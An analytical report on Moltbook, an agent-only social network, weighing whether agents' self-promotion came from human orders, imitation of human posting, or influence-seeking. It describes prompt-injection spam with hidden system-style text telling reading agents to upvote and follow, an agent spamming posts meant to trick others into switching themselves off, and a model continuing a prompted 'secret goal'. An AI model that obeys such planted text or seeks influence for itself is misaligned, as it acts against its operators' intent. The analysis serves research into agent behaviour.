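# Are self-promoting AI agents imitating human social media or seeking influence?

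## What are agent-only social networks, and how did agents promote themselves there?

An agent-only social network is a website where AI agents post, comment and vote, while humans may only watch. The best-known example is Moltbook, a discussion forum that opened on 28 January 2026 and drew worldwide attention within days. Many of its agents behaved like people trying to get ahead on social media. They asked for followers, advertised projects, published manifestos, and in a few cases declared themselves kings. This report uses "self-promotion" to mean any post that serves to raise the poster's own standing, whatever the agent's reason for writing it.

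### From language model to agent

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next in a text. Other software picks one of the likely fragments, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to produce whole pages. The model gets this ability mainly from pretraining, in which developers run it over a vast body of mostly human text and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that the fragment that actually came next gets a higher probability. Forum threads are an important part of that text. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, an essay from Moltbook's first days, counts Reddit among the prime sources of AI training data.

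A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever kind of text it is given, such as a recipe or a quarrel. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations, then reward the answers that human raters, other models or automatic checks score highly. Afterwards the model writes by default as one character, the helpful assistant, though it can still write as many others. Such a character is usually called a persona, and it is useful to distinguish the persona from the model that produces it.

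An LLM agent is a language model combined with software that gives it tools and memory, so that it can act over many steps. Without software that stores and resupplies earlier material, a model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. The user who sets up an agent and writes its instructions is its operator. Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. (It was previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, which is why Moltbook's agents are called "molts" or "moltys".) Pillay (2026) explains in *Moltbook Is a Social Network for AI Bots. Here's How It Works* that OpenClaw keeps a model of the operator's choice running around the clock, lets it take actions online, and sends the operator updates through apps like WhatsApp. In early February 2026, Pillay had the impression that most agents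 on the site ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so the early posts mostly show how that generation of models behaved.

OpenClaw keeps an agent's character and habits in ordinary text files:

- The persona file, SOUL.md, describes who the agent should be. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) quotes principles from OpenClaw's own version, among them "have opinions" and "earn trust through competence".
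- Memory files such as MEMORY.md hold notes from earlier sessions. They rarely contain a full record of what the agent has read, because a model can take in only so much text at once.
- A skill file, SKILL.md, explains how to do some particular thing. Moltbook's skill file explains how to use Moltbook.
- HEARTBEAT.md lists jobs for the agent to do at regular intervals without a prompt from its operator. The timer that wakes the agent for them is its heartbeat.

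These files sit on the operator's own machine or server. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that nobody can reach them from Moltbook. This makes motive hard to judge, because a researcher who downloads every post on the site still cannot see whether a boastful agent's persona file includes an instruction to boast.

*Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how agents joined Moltbook as of 30 January. The operator sends the agent one message with a link to the skill file. The agent downloads the file, runs the commands in it to register an account, and adds an entry to its heartbeat list to fetch and follow a further instruction file from Moltbook's server if at least four hours have passed since its last visit. A later version quoted in *Form Without Function* (2026) shortens the interval to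 30 minutes. On each visit, the agent reads the feed, may comment or post, records the time and stops.

So an agent can post for weeks without its operator typing anything. Even then, humans still influence it through the operator's persona file and the platform's instructions, which encourage posting. *Form Without Function* finds the lines "communities need participation to thrive" and "be the friend who shows up" in the platform's instructions. Agents fetch these instructions again on every visit, so whoever runs the server can change what thousands of them read next.

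### Moltbook from launch to late 2026

Before Moltbook, Chirper.ai offered short-message posting for AI agents only. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual verdict on Chirper.ai as "performative mimicry of human data rather than goal-directed behavior", so the suspicion that such agents merely imitate people predates Moltbook. Moltbook added agents that also did work outside the network. Many handled their operators' files and accounts, and some controlled real cryptocurrency wallets.

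The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built the site with the help of his own AI assistant and modelled it on Reddit. Agents post in topic forums called "submolts" and comment and vote on each other's posts. An upvote adds one point to the author's karma and a downvote subtracts one. A screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows a karma leaderboard on the homepage, beneath the motto "Humans welcome to observe."

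Despite its motto, the site does not fully keep humans out. Posts arrive through a programming interface, with no "post" button for people, and an operator claims an agent by publishing a code on X. In February the site added a puzzle that language models solve faster than people do. An operator can still dictate a post, or write a script that sends the puzzle to a model. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports that its data cannot be used to distinguish autonomous agents from those that a human directs or operates outright.

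Moltbook grew very quickly. Jiang and colleagues counted 39 posts on 28 January, 351 on the 29th, 6,565 on the 30th and 37,420 on the 31st. By the end of that day, 12,684 agents had created at least one post or submolt. Moltbook's own counter soon showed over 1.5 million agents, which Pillay considers almost certainly too high, since one user alone claimed to have registered 500,000 accounts. The claimed number of registered agents stayed far above the number of active ones. When Meta bought the site on 10 March 2026, and Schlicht and co-founder Ben Parr joined the company's Superintelligence Labs, the claimed total was roughly 2.8 million, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, which collected data until 29 March, found 175,036 distinct agents. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*,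 a paper they revised in October, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed over 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents. The number of posts was much higher than in March, though the number of agents posting had barely grown.

The site was still running in the autumn, but its content and most active accounts had changed. The Brazilian magazine Exame sampled 24,538 posts up to 1 October for *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) and sorted them by keyword. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, whereas the ten busiest accounts in the viral phase wrote 6%. Mentions of the site's lobster-themed religion had dropped from 16.7% of posts to 0.7%, while talk about the engineering of agents had risen from 15.7% to 27.6%. Keyword counts are crude, but a change this large means that the behaviour that made Moltbook famous belongs mainly to its first days. Nearly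 all of the examples below date from the last days of January and the start of February 2026.

### The behaviour to be explained

The simplest kind of self-promotion is asking for followers. *Moltbook Anatomy*, altsoph's analysis of about 24,000 early posts, highlights the agent Rosa, which wrote repeatedly about losing its memory at the end of every session. Its post "Follow Me Back" proposes mutual following as a form of insurance: "Not for karma. For continuity." Rosa put up nearly identical posts every few hours, which could be persistence but could equally be because it had no record of having already posted.

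Some agents studied what made posts and accounts successful. Astral Codex Ten found a post on "What The Top Ten Posts Have In Common", a genre familiar from human platforms. A second Astral Codex Ten essay, *Moltbook*, describes agents that offered to explain the "posting secrets" of the best-known accounts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reproduces a profile in which one agent gave its current occupation as "speedrunning Moltbook karma".

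Some agents also promoted themselves by preaching about productivity. In "The Nightly Build", the agent Ronin scolded agents that wait for a prompt: "That is reactive. That is a tool." Specter (2026), in *The Nightly Build*, reports that Ronin's routine was to start work at three in the morning, fix one small annoyance for its sleeping operator, and have a report ready at breakfast. The post had more than 320 upvotes by 30 January. Several other agents, including Senator_Tommy, preached similar messages in a tone that LinkedIn readers would recognize.

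Some agents with larger ambitions wrote founding documents. One agent created a submolt for the Claw Republic, the "first government & society of molts", and supplied a manifesto. At the time, several new submolts of all kinds were appearing every minute. Astral Codex Ten looked at their welcome posts and judged that the submolts came from many different agents rather than a single script by the site's owner.

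Other manifestos set agents against humans. "We Did Not Come Here to Obey" rejects the role of a tool and calls on agents to mobilise. Its full title begins with $SHIPYARD, the name of a cryptocurrency token, and a companion post announces that the token is on sale. Jiang and colleagues found 4,535 nearly identical posts under the name of the agent Hackerclaw, built around slogans like "AI Agents United – No more humans". Many came less than ten seconds apart, although the site's rules allowed only one post every 30 minutes.

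Agents began claiming to be king on the morning of 31 January, when the agent Shellraiser published a coronation-style message. The post soon showed more upvotes than the site had agents. Within minutes of the message, a rival posted "I Am KingMolt – Your Rightful Ruler Has Arrived" and asked for upvotes as pledges of loyalty. Both agents had tokens to sell. One unimpressed agent wrote that it had seen "less desperate energy" from people begging for followers in chat groups at three in the morning.

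Agents recruited for religions in several ways. The agent TokhyAgent left invitations to join Emergence, a vaguely mystical creed about awakening machines, under hundreds of other agents' posts. In Crustafarianism, the lobster religion, the first 64 agents to join became prophets with the right to add verses to its scripture. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* mentions that the agent behind it also built a website for the faith. The Church of MEOWL promised that "holders" would be spared when Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, rises. The word "holders" suggests people who own a token, so this was probably a sales pitch too.

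Much of the promotion on this list is commercial, and it often serves a human's interests. Eudaemon_0, a widely admired agent, campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents and recommended an app that turned out to have been built by its own operator. An agent that promotes its operator's product also gains attention for itself, and readers can't tell from the post alone which of the two mattered.

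### How common it was, and what drew votes

Jiang and colleagues provide the first broad count. They downloaded the 44,411 posts that Moltbook's interface returned from before 1 February 2026. Two annotators read a random sample of 381 and defined nine topics. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the human labels on about 92% of the sample, so the researchers used it to label the rest. The model could not read 35 posts, which left 44,376.

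| Topic | What it covers | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Socializing | Greetings, check-ins, small talk | 32.41% |
| Viewpoint | Opinions on philosophy, power, aesthetics | 20.34% |
| Technology | Bugs, tools, system integration | 11.80% |
| Identity | Memory, consciousness, existence | 11.08% |
| Promotion | Project launches, announcements, recruitment | 9.96% |
| Economics | Tokens, tips, trading signals | 9.03% |
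| Spam | Test posts and flooding | 3.37% |
| Politics | Governments, policies, political figures | 1.41% |
| Others | Everything else | 0.59% |

About one post in ten was promotion as Jiang and colleagues define it. Their category includes plain announcements of useful tools, which aren't necessarily self-promotion. It also misses some self-promotion because each post has only one label, so a token launch counts as economics and a plea for followers may well count as socializing. The true share of self-promotion could be much higher than 10%, but this table isn't enough to determine it.

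The mix also shifted quickly as the site grew. Socializing fell from 61.5% of posts on 28 January to 31.8% on 31 January, by which time economics, promotion and politics together made up about a fifth. Human forums have also moved from greetings to selling as they grew, but the same shift would happen on any site where cryptocurrency owners had just learned they could get free publicity.

The proportions are very different among the most upvoted posts, where seven of the top ten claim a crown or promote a token. Shellraiser's message ranks first, "The Coronation of KingMolt" third and the $SHIPYARD manifesto fifth. Seven of the ten most upvoted posts are also among the ten most downvoted, but the overlap is weak evidence of disapproval because downvotes were so few (1,294 for Shellraiser's message, against 316,857 upvotes). The other three most downvoted posts are one that admits to tricking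 agents into upvoting it, one that dares agents to run a command from a stranger, and one whose author claims to be a human intruder.

The vote totals are not evidence that agents love kings, because some thirteen thousand active agents voting once each could not have produced hundreds of thousands of votes. The rankings from before Shellraiser arrived are probably a better guide to what the agents themselves upvoted. Astral Codex Ten found that the top post then was an account of a coding job done well, followed by a complaint in Chinese about the embarrassment of forgetting things.

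*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reprints a post of 31 January in which an agent calls Moltbook a "reward-function arcade" where noise is rewarded more than usefulness. The agent argues that if karma is the game, agents will optimise for karma. This is one of several competing explanations for the agents' behaviour.

### Three candidate explanations

Under the instruction explanation, an agent promotes itself because its operator or the platform told it to. Under the imitation explanation, it does so because people promote themselves in similar settings in the human text it learned from. Under the influence-seeking explanation, it does so because it chooses its actions to increase its own influence.

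These can combine, even within a single post. For example, an operator might write "get us noticed" in a persona file, and the model might follow that instruction by imitating human influencers whose posts were in its training data. If the agent then checks its karma and writes its next post to earn more, it has begun to choose actions by their effect on its standing, no matter who first gave it the idea.

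## How much of the self-promotion was written or ordered by humans?

If an operator tells an agent to declare itself king, the post is evidence that the agent follows orders, but we learn little from it about whether models imitate influencers or seek influence for themselves. So it makes sense to set aside posts that humans wrote or ordered before comparing the other two explanations.

Humans can shape an agent's post in four ways:

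- A person writes the text and publishes it through an agent's account.
- An operator gives the agent a specific order, such as to found a religion or advertise a certain token. The order can be a chat message or a line in the persona file.
- An operator gives a vague order, such as "go viral", and the model works out how.
- The platform suggests topics in the skill file.

When a human dictates a post or gives specific orders, the model has little choice about what to promote. Posts written under vague orders can still be evidence about imitation or influence-seeking, because the model makes many of those choices itself. Most of the evidence below is from late January and February 2026, when most agents probably ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

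### Posts that humans wrote or scripted

In Moltbook's first days, posting as an agent took very little skill. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a database key that its researchers found in the code the site sent to every visitor's browser. With the key, they could read every agent's login credentials and edit live posts. Moltbook closed the last of these holes at 01:00 UTC on 1 February. Even without them, people could pose as agents by sending their own text through the site's programming interface.

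Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher investigated the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led back to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist.

Wiz also found that only about 17,000 human owners stood behind the 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 agents per owner. This ratio reveals little about who wrote the posts, though it is often cited as evidence that Moltbook was a human performance. Somebody with 88 agents would struggle to write for all of them by hand. The average is also misleading. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset of the site's accounts and interactions, links 2,328 agents to the X account of Moltbook's creator and only four to the next largest owner, a gap it attributes to maintenance and testing. Among agents that posted, the ratio was much lower. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026)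 identified 18,651 owner accounts for a dataset of 22,020 agents, or about 1.2 agents per owner.

The best-known case of self-promotion, Shellraiser's coronation, was probably a human's scheme. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, inferred from its impossible total of 316,416 upvotes that the operator had found a way to manufacture karma. The operator probably wanted to promote a Shellraiser memecoin (a cryptocurrency token that trades mostly on attention), which showed a market value of $4.35 million. Alexander doubted that figure, but he thought a human had orchestrated the whole campaign and that it was no evidence about AI behaviour.

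KingMolt, the rival king, looks no more popular, with 502,223 karma but only 18 followers in the database that Wiz opened. According to Wiz's timeline, Moltbook also did not secure its tables of votes and follows until 1 February, which is another reason to distrust the early rankings.

Other campaigns relied on volume. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) attributed 7,179 spam posts on 31 January to the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman, which probably had the same operator. A script published 4,999 of them in one minute. Some began with a friendly greeting and contained hidden text, formatted like system instructions, meant to make any agent reading it upvote and follow. These posts were self-promotion, but a human designed the campaign.

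On 5 February, four accounts called EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone flooded the site with comments. Li found that they wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments collected up to that day, or 32%. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. They mostly chose new posts with few upvotes, where a comment is easy to see. Li infers that one person ran all four from a script. In a revised version of the paper, Li reports that the four accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary agents, which fits a language model working from many prompts better than one person typing. The four accounts wrote only 0.5% of comments from 5 to 10 February.

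Humans were therefore responsible for a lot of the most visible promotion. But these campaigns came from a handful of accounts and don't explain why so many other agents promoted themselves too.

### What operators asked for

Very few operators have disclosed their instructions. Alexander searched X for people who discussed their Moltbook prompts and found four cases, including one agent that described its own. Most of the prompts were some version of "go viral" or "be crazy". Four cases are too few to show what was typical, and people who dictated a famous post have good reason not to say so. After reading widely on the site, Alexander guessed that the usual prompt was something like "write something interesting".

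Some operators seem to have asked for even less. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) quotes a 29 January post in which the agent S1nth says its operator told it to go and post while he scrolled on his phone. An agent's account of its own instructions isn't very reliable, though. Alexander found an agent that claimed it "used to spend weeks" debating software designs, which no agent of the time could have done.

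Operators' claims can be doubtful too. The operator of samaltman said the agent had been told to save the environment and then decided by itself to spam the site with messages meant to trick other agents into switching themselves off. Alexander didn't believe this. The operator behind Crustafarianism said the religion organised itself overnight, and Alexander suspected human guidance there as well. Both operators stood to gain from a story about an agent acting alone.

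Operators seem most likely to have given specific orders for commercial promotion. Several agents that wrote about independence for AIs also advertised products connected to their operators. One offered other agents a dollar in cryptocurrency to review its operator's product and post about it, and at least one of them appears to have collected the money. An agent that accepts such an offer promotes a stranger's product even though its own operator never asked it to.

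The persona file matters most for judging motive because it works as a standing order. To test how much it controls, Wilson, Dang and colleagues ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week in spring 2026, with about 400 sessions each (*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, 2026). Five of the agents, including one with OpenClaw's default persona, ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their persona files. An "Oracle" told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, an "Explainer" averaged 261, and the default agent averaged 92. A "Contrarian" used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the default agent. Changing the model had a smaller effect on length, with averages from 92 to 216 words.

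The experiment probably overstates the influence of persona files a little, because the message that woke these agents told them to engage "per your SOUL.md personality". It also didn't measure self-promotion. Still, the results make it very plausible that one line about ambition in a persona file could produce weeks of boasting without further input from the operator.

### What the platform suggested

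According to Li, Moltbook's skill file suggested that agents post about how they had recently helped their human, ask for help with a difficult problem, or start a conversation about life as an agent. Lewis adds that it recommended rewarding interesting content and starting submolts, the site's communities. An agent that founded a submolt may therefore have been following a suggestion rather than acting on ambition.

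Li searched for posts that matched the three ideas and found 2,833, or 3.1% of the total. These posts averaged 73 upvotes, compared with 18 for other posts. The skill file probably influenced more than 3% of posts, since Li's search relied on set phrases such as "helped my human" and "need advice". The broader phrase "my human", which Li also attributes to the skill file, appeared in 17.2% of posts before the site shut down in early February.

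None of these suggestions is to boast, recruit followers or sell a token. In Li's first dataset, posts that matched them were slightly less promotional than the rest (19.6% against 21.8%). So the skill file can explain why agents posted so often about their humans and their problems, but it doesn't explain the kings and manifestos. OpenClaw's default persona file might have contributed. The version Lewis consulted includes the line "You're becoming someone", which encourages an agent to have a strong identity, but not to gather a following.

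### Using timing to detect human prompts

Li, a management scholar at Tsinghua University, tried to estimate human involvement across the whole site using only public data. An agent left alone becomes active at regular intervals set by its heartbeat, so its posts should be fairly evenly spaced. A human can tell it to post at any time, which should make the spacing uneven.

To measure unevenness, Li takes the gaps between an agent's successive posts and calculates their coefficient of variation:

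coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

Suppose an agent posts six times, with gaps of 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 hours. The mean gap is 4 hours. The squared distances from the mean are 1, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 1, which average 0.5. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.7 hours. Dividing it by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of about 0.18.

Another agent also posts six times in 20 hours, but with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 14, 0.5 and 4.5 hours. The mean gap is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 5.2 hours, so the coefficient of variation is about 1.3.

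Li treats a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and one above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting. Posts at completely random times would have a coefficient of about 1.0, so the agents Li calls "irregular" are those that post in bunches.

Li released the first version of the paper on 7 February and a revised one, with more data, on 12 February. The results changed a lot in five days:

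| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 91,792 | 226,938 |
| Agents | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Posts needed to classify an agent | 3 | 5 |
| Agents classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Regular (below 0.5) | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Mixed (0.5 to 1.0) | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Irregular (above 1.0) | 36.8% | 54.8% |

Li attributes the shift to the longer period and to leaving comments out of the calculation. In both versions, most agents posted too rarely to be classified.

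### Does irregular timing mean a human order?

In an August reply to Li, the philosopher Lewis accepts that very regular posting is good evidence of automation, but points out that irregular posting has many causes besides human prompts. An agent may start running because somebody mentioned it. The site may limit how often the agent can post, its operator may close the laptop or run out of credit, or the agent may read the feed and decide not to post.

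Visits without a post have a large effect on the coefficient, even when nothing else varies. If an agent wakes exactly on schedule and posts on each visit with probability p, the coefficient over many posts is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half of its visits scores about 0.71, which Li would class as mixed. An agent counts as regular only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its visits. Randomly skipping posts can't by itself push the long-run coefficient above 1.0, but skipping posts and spending a day offline easily can.

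Lewis also shows that some agents posted far too fast for a human to be typing. In eleven days, Eudaemon_0 wrote 6,224 comments, nearly half of them within five seconds of the previous one. Two comments of more than 700 characters each came less than a thousandth of a second apart. Such patterns rule out a person typing each comment live, but the operator could still have told the agent what to campaign for, so Lewis goes too far in concluding that they rule out human puppeteering.

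The same limitation applies to Li's method. Timing is at best evidence of what triggered a post, while the instruction explanation is about who decided its content. An agent whose persona file contains the instruction "promote my token on every visit" would post very regularly. Li's data may include an example, a group of 156 posts about "CLAW Mint", 64% of them from agents that posted regularly. Li calls these discussions technical, but "$CLAW" is on Li's list of cryptocurrency keywords.

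#### The content of irregular agents' posts

The first version of Li's paper compared when agents posted with what they wrote. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored each post for supposed signs of human influence, such as promotion, signs of a completed task or a theatrical AI identity. Elevated scores were more than five times as common among the agents that posted most irregularly (5.5%) as among those that posted most regularly (1.0%), but they were uncommon in both groups, and timing accounted for only about 3% of the variation in scores.

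Li's score also isn't a neutral measure here, because it counts promotion as a sign of human influence even when agents promote themselves without human orders.

In the revised version, which relied on keyword patterns, timing was no longer related to content or to the type of owner account. Li now describes the three as independent dimensions of human involvement. But the first version had argued that if timing were just random variation, one would expect it to be unrelated to content or owners. By that standard, the revised results count against the method.

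#### Where six famous themes began

Li also looked for the first agent to post on each of six themes.

| Theme | Timing of the first agent to post |
|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular |
| Crustafarianism | Very irregular |
| Cryptocurrency | Very irregular |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed |
| "My human" | Too few posts to classify |
| Secret languages | Too few posts to classify |

Li emphasises that none of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the originators could be classified, and regular agents were a minority overall. If 26.5% of agents are regular, four picked at random would include no regular one about 29% of the time, or about half the time with the revised figure of 15.3%.

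The consciousness case is especially doubtful. Li describes the first post as a discussion of error correction in several fields, and considers it too sophisticated for "an untrained system". But the models on Moltbook were trained, and could easily write such a post. Li doesn't name the agent, but the description fits a post by Dominus, "Error Correction is Everywhere". Lewis found that Dominus published a 601-character comment that same night, less than half a second after its previous one, so software was running the account for at least part of the night.

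The revised version raises the number of themes with signs of human origin from three to four by also counting a theme as human-seeded if its share of posts more than halved after the site's shutdown. Hostility to humans qualifies because it fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. But "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%, and Li attributes that phrase to the platform. Themes can fade for many reasons, including loss of novelty.

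#### The shutdown

Li tests the method mainly on the shutdown that followed the security breach. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, by Li's account, and reset every agent's login, so humans had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first.

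This may be largely an artefact of the site's outage. An agent that left exactly four hours between posts ten times, and 44 hours once because the site was down, would have a coefficient of about 1.5. Li's method would class it as irregular even if no human had prompted it to post. Agents that came back quickly after the outage are the most likely to have such a gap, and Li describes no correction for it.

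Li's account of the shutdown has other problems. In the revised version, Li also claims that heartbeat-driven agents resumed posting before human operators returned, the opposite of the paper's headline conclusion. The stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart, and *When Agents Talk* records posts more than three hours after the stated start. Li's data include comments from 2 February, in the middle of the supposed outage. Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure, with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

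The change in content after the shutdown is more informative. Promotional posts made up 13% of the total on 27–28 January, 21% on 31 January and 28% after the restart on 3 February. Li suggests that people with something to sell had the strongest reason to reconnect quickly, which seems right to me, though it doesn't show who wrote the posts. These figures are higher than the 10% that Jiang and colleagues found with a narrower category, because Li counts cryptocurrency and engagement-seeking posts as promotion.

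#### The "decay of human influence"

Finally, Li reports that human influence halves roughly every 0.65 steps down a chain of replies, but the calculation mostly measures length. In threads that irregular agents started, average length fell from 108 words in the opening post to 19 words two replies down. Threads that regular agents started, where Li assumes no human was involved, showed nearly the same drop, from 113 words to 22. The simplest explanation for both drops is that replies are shorter than posts.

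### What remains to be explained

Li's percentages therefore don't estimate how much of the self-promotion humans ordered, and nobody else has produced a good estimate. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) sensibly treats its findings as patterns on the site, not as clean evidence about independent agents, because one human may control several agents or pose as an agent.

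Shellraiser's votes, the Hackerclaw flood and most token advertising are best explained by human orders, so they should carry little weight in the rest of the argument. The cases that matter are those in which the model chose what to write, with a vague order or none. Rosa's requests for followers and Ronin's posts preaching productivity may belong here. Ronin's account posts at machine speed, like Eudaemon_0's, with 225 of its 521 gaps between items shorter than five seconds, but its persona file is hidden, as are those of the other agents.

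When an operator orders an agent to "go viral", the agent's efforts to get attention aren't evidence that the model seeks influence of its own accord, because the operator asked for them. But the model added details the operator didn't specify, such as a coronation, a creed or a manifesto, and it was trained on a great many human examples of these.

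## How would imitation of human social media produce this behaviour?

Under the imitation explanation, a model told to "go viral" comes up with a coronation because a Moltbook page resembles the forums in its training data where people show off for votes. This explanation doesn't require the model to be seeking a following.

### From a page to a post

During pretraining, a model predicts the next fragment of text better if it can identify the kind of document, since different text follows "Dear all" in a resignation letter than in a wedding invitation. Nobody labels the documents, so the model learns to use clues such as layout, spelling, tone and vote counts. It also has to track who is speaking, because someone boasting in a forum thread writes different replies from someone mocking the boast.

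The model uses the same skill when it runs an agent. Each time the heartbeat wakes an agent on Moltbook, the software gives the model a context, which is all the text it can take into account as it writes. The context contains the agent's own files, the site's instructions and the posts the agent has just fetched. Humans wrote much of this text, which is why *When Agents Talk* describes a Moltbook agent as "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor". But the posts come mostly from other accounts, and the agent's operator has little control over them.

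Most pages in the training data with usernames, scores and replies come from human forums. People on those forums ask for votes, explain how to get noticed and announce their projects, so a model that continues such a page in the usual way will sometimes do the same.

Fortune contrasts this with a 2017 Facebook experiment in which chatbots drifted away from ordinary English. Those bots were trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour helps to reach a goal. An imitating agent doesn't need such experience on the site, so it can write a polished plea for followers in its first post, before it has received any votes.

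### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model distinguishes only two kinds of forum. On a "workshop" forum people trade advice, and 5% of posts are promotional. On a "contest" forum people compete for attention, and 60% are. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the model can tell only that it is writing on some forum, it gives the workshop an 80% chance and the contest 20%. The chance that it writes a promotional post is then:

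0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 60% = 16%

If the page also has a leaderboard, and leaderboards are three times as common on contest forums as on other forums, the odds that this is a contest rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%. The chance of a promotional post rises to 29%. If the top post is also a boast, the odds rise much further, to 9:1, because boasts are 12 times as common on contest forums (60% against 5%).

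| What the page shows | Chance that it is a contest forum | Chance that the next post is promotional |
|---|---|---|
| A forum, with no other clues | 20% | 16% |
| A leaderboard | 43% | 29% |
| A leaderboard and a plain top post | 24% | 18% |
| A leaderboard and a boastful top post | 90% | 55% |
| A leaderboard and two boastful top posts | 99% | 59% |

The agent has the same instructions in every row, and only the page changes. Training pushes a model's predictions towards the result of this sum, although nobody programs the model to calculate it.

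Sorting by votes can make the effect stronger. In a simple example, many agents, none of them trying to gain anything, each see a leaderboard and one top post, write one post, and then repeat the process with the new posts. If the site picks each top post at random, the promotional share stays at 29%. If a promotional post is instead three times as likely as a plain one to reach the top, 29% of all posts in the first round are promotional, but 55% of the top posts are. After agents read those top posts, the promotional share of new posts rises to 38% in the next round and 42% in the one after, then levels off at about 44%.

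The extra votes may come, for example, from agents that upvote boasts because people do, or from an operator who cheats, as Shellraiser's operator probably did. If the operator cheated, one person's exploit could have made other agents more boastful, even though nobody told them to boast.

The example is exaggerated in two ways. Its agents treat the top post as typical, but a model trained on many forums should have learned that top posts are unusual. Real agents also have a persona file and a default assistant character, which both reduce the page's influence.

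### Genres, human types and fictional machines

"Imitating social media" can mean copying several things, the simplest of which is a genre. "What The Top Ten Posts Have In Common" is a growth-tips post, a genre with its own style of title and kind of advice. A model can write such a post without adopting any particular personality.

An agent may also copy a human type, such as the influencer or the start-up founder. For example, Astral Codex Ten remarks that most of the agents that preached productivity, like many people in Silicon Valley, spent so much time praising building and shipping software that they never built anything. The founder of the Claw Republic resembles another human type. Alexander recognised himself in it, and wrote in an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay that he too had started a make-believe nation when he first discovered social media.

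Many of the manifestos seem closer to fiction about AI. "We Did Not Come Here to Obey" could be a speech from a film about a robot uprising. Models have learned this material well and sometimes apply it to themselves. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 had to explain how it differed from other assistants. The testers wrote the start of its private reasoning, a sentence about being careful not to reveal "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns everything into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded that goal.

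People can write in this genre too. One widely shared Moltbook post complained that agents always perform for a public audience. According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review found that a human pretending to be a bot had written it.

It matters which of these an agent is copying, because each should respond to different changes. If Moltbook hid its votes and karma, growth-tips posts should become rarer, but an agent playing a founder would probably still post advice about shipping products. The rebel machine role depends on reminders that the writer is an AI among other AIs, so it should appear less often on a site without them.

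### From simulators to the persona selection model

The theory behind the imitation explanation is older than Moltbook. *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a language model to the laws of physics, which apply to both a rock and a person with plans but don't share the person's plans. Janus calls the trained network a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. The network doesn't share its characters' goals, since it would just as readily write a character with the opposite goal, or make a character's scheme fail because the story called for it.

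Janus calls the general principle the prediction orthogonality thesis. A model trained to predict can simulate agents that pursue any goal, with any degree of skill up to the model's own limit. So a boastful agent on Moltbook could be very good at getting attention even if the underlying network had no such goal.

*Simulators* also gives a reason to expect pretraining to produce that indifference. The next passage a model reads in pretraining doesn't depend on what it has just written, so it never gains by influencing what comes next, unlike a person who posts on a forum and can benefit later from the followers they gain.

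"Simulation" is best understood here as a description of the text a model produces. It doesn't imply that the network contains a working copy of an influencer's mind, because a model could predict an influencer's posts through processes very unlike human thought.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses these ideas to describe chatbots. Its starting point is that a model given a few examples of a pattern will usually "carry on in the same vein". A chatbot begins with a short description of a character, which the conversation then extends or overwrites. A user can therefore lead the chatbot into a very different role without meaning to. On Moltbook, the persona file provides the description, and thousands of other accounts continue the conversation.

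Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show why we shouldn't picture a model as an actor who has studied a part in advance. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model without hidden notes never settles on one and just makes each answer fit the earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks for the object, the model may name a different one when it regenerates its answer. Similarly, a model that has begun a slightly vain post may not have settled on being an influencer. Several characters still fit what it has written so far, and each new sentence rules some out.

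This applies most clearly to models that have only been pretrained. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the behaviour of these models is "role-play all the way down", with no agenda underneath. They say it is unclear how further training affects this, and that the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down. The models on Moltbook had all had a great deal of further training, so the 2023 argument can't settle what they were doing.

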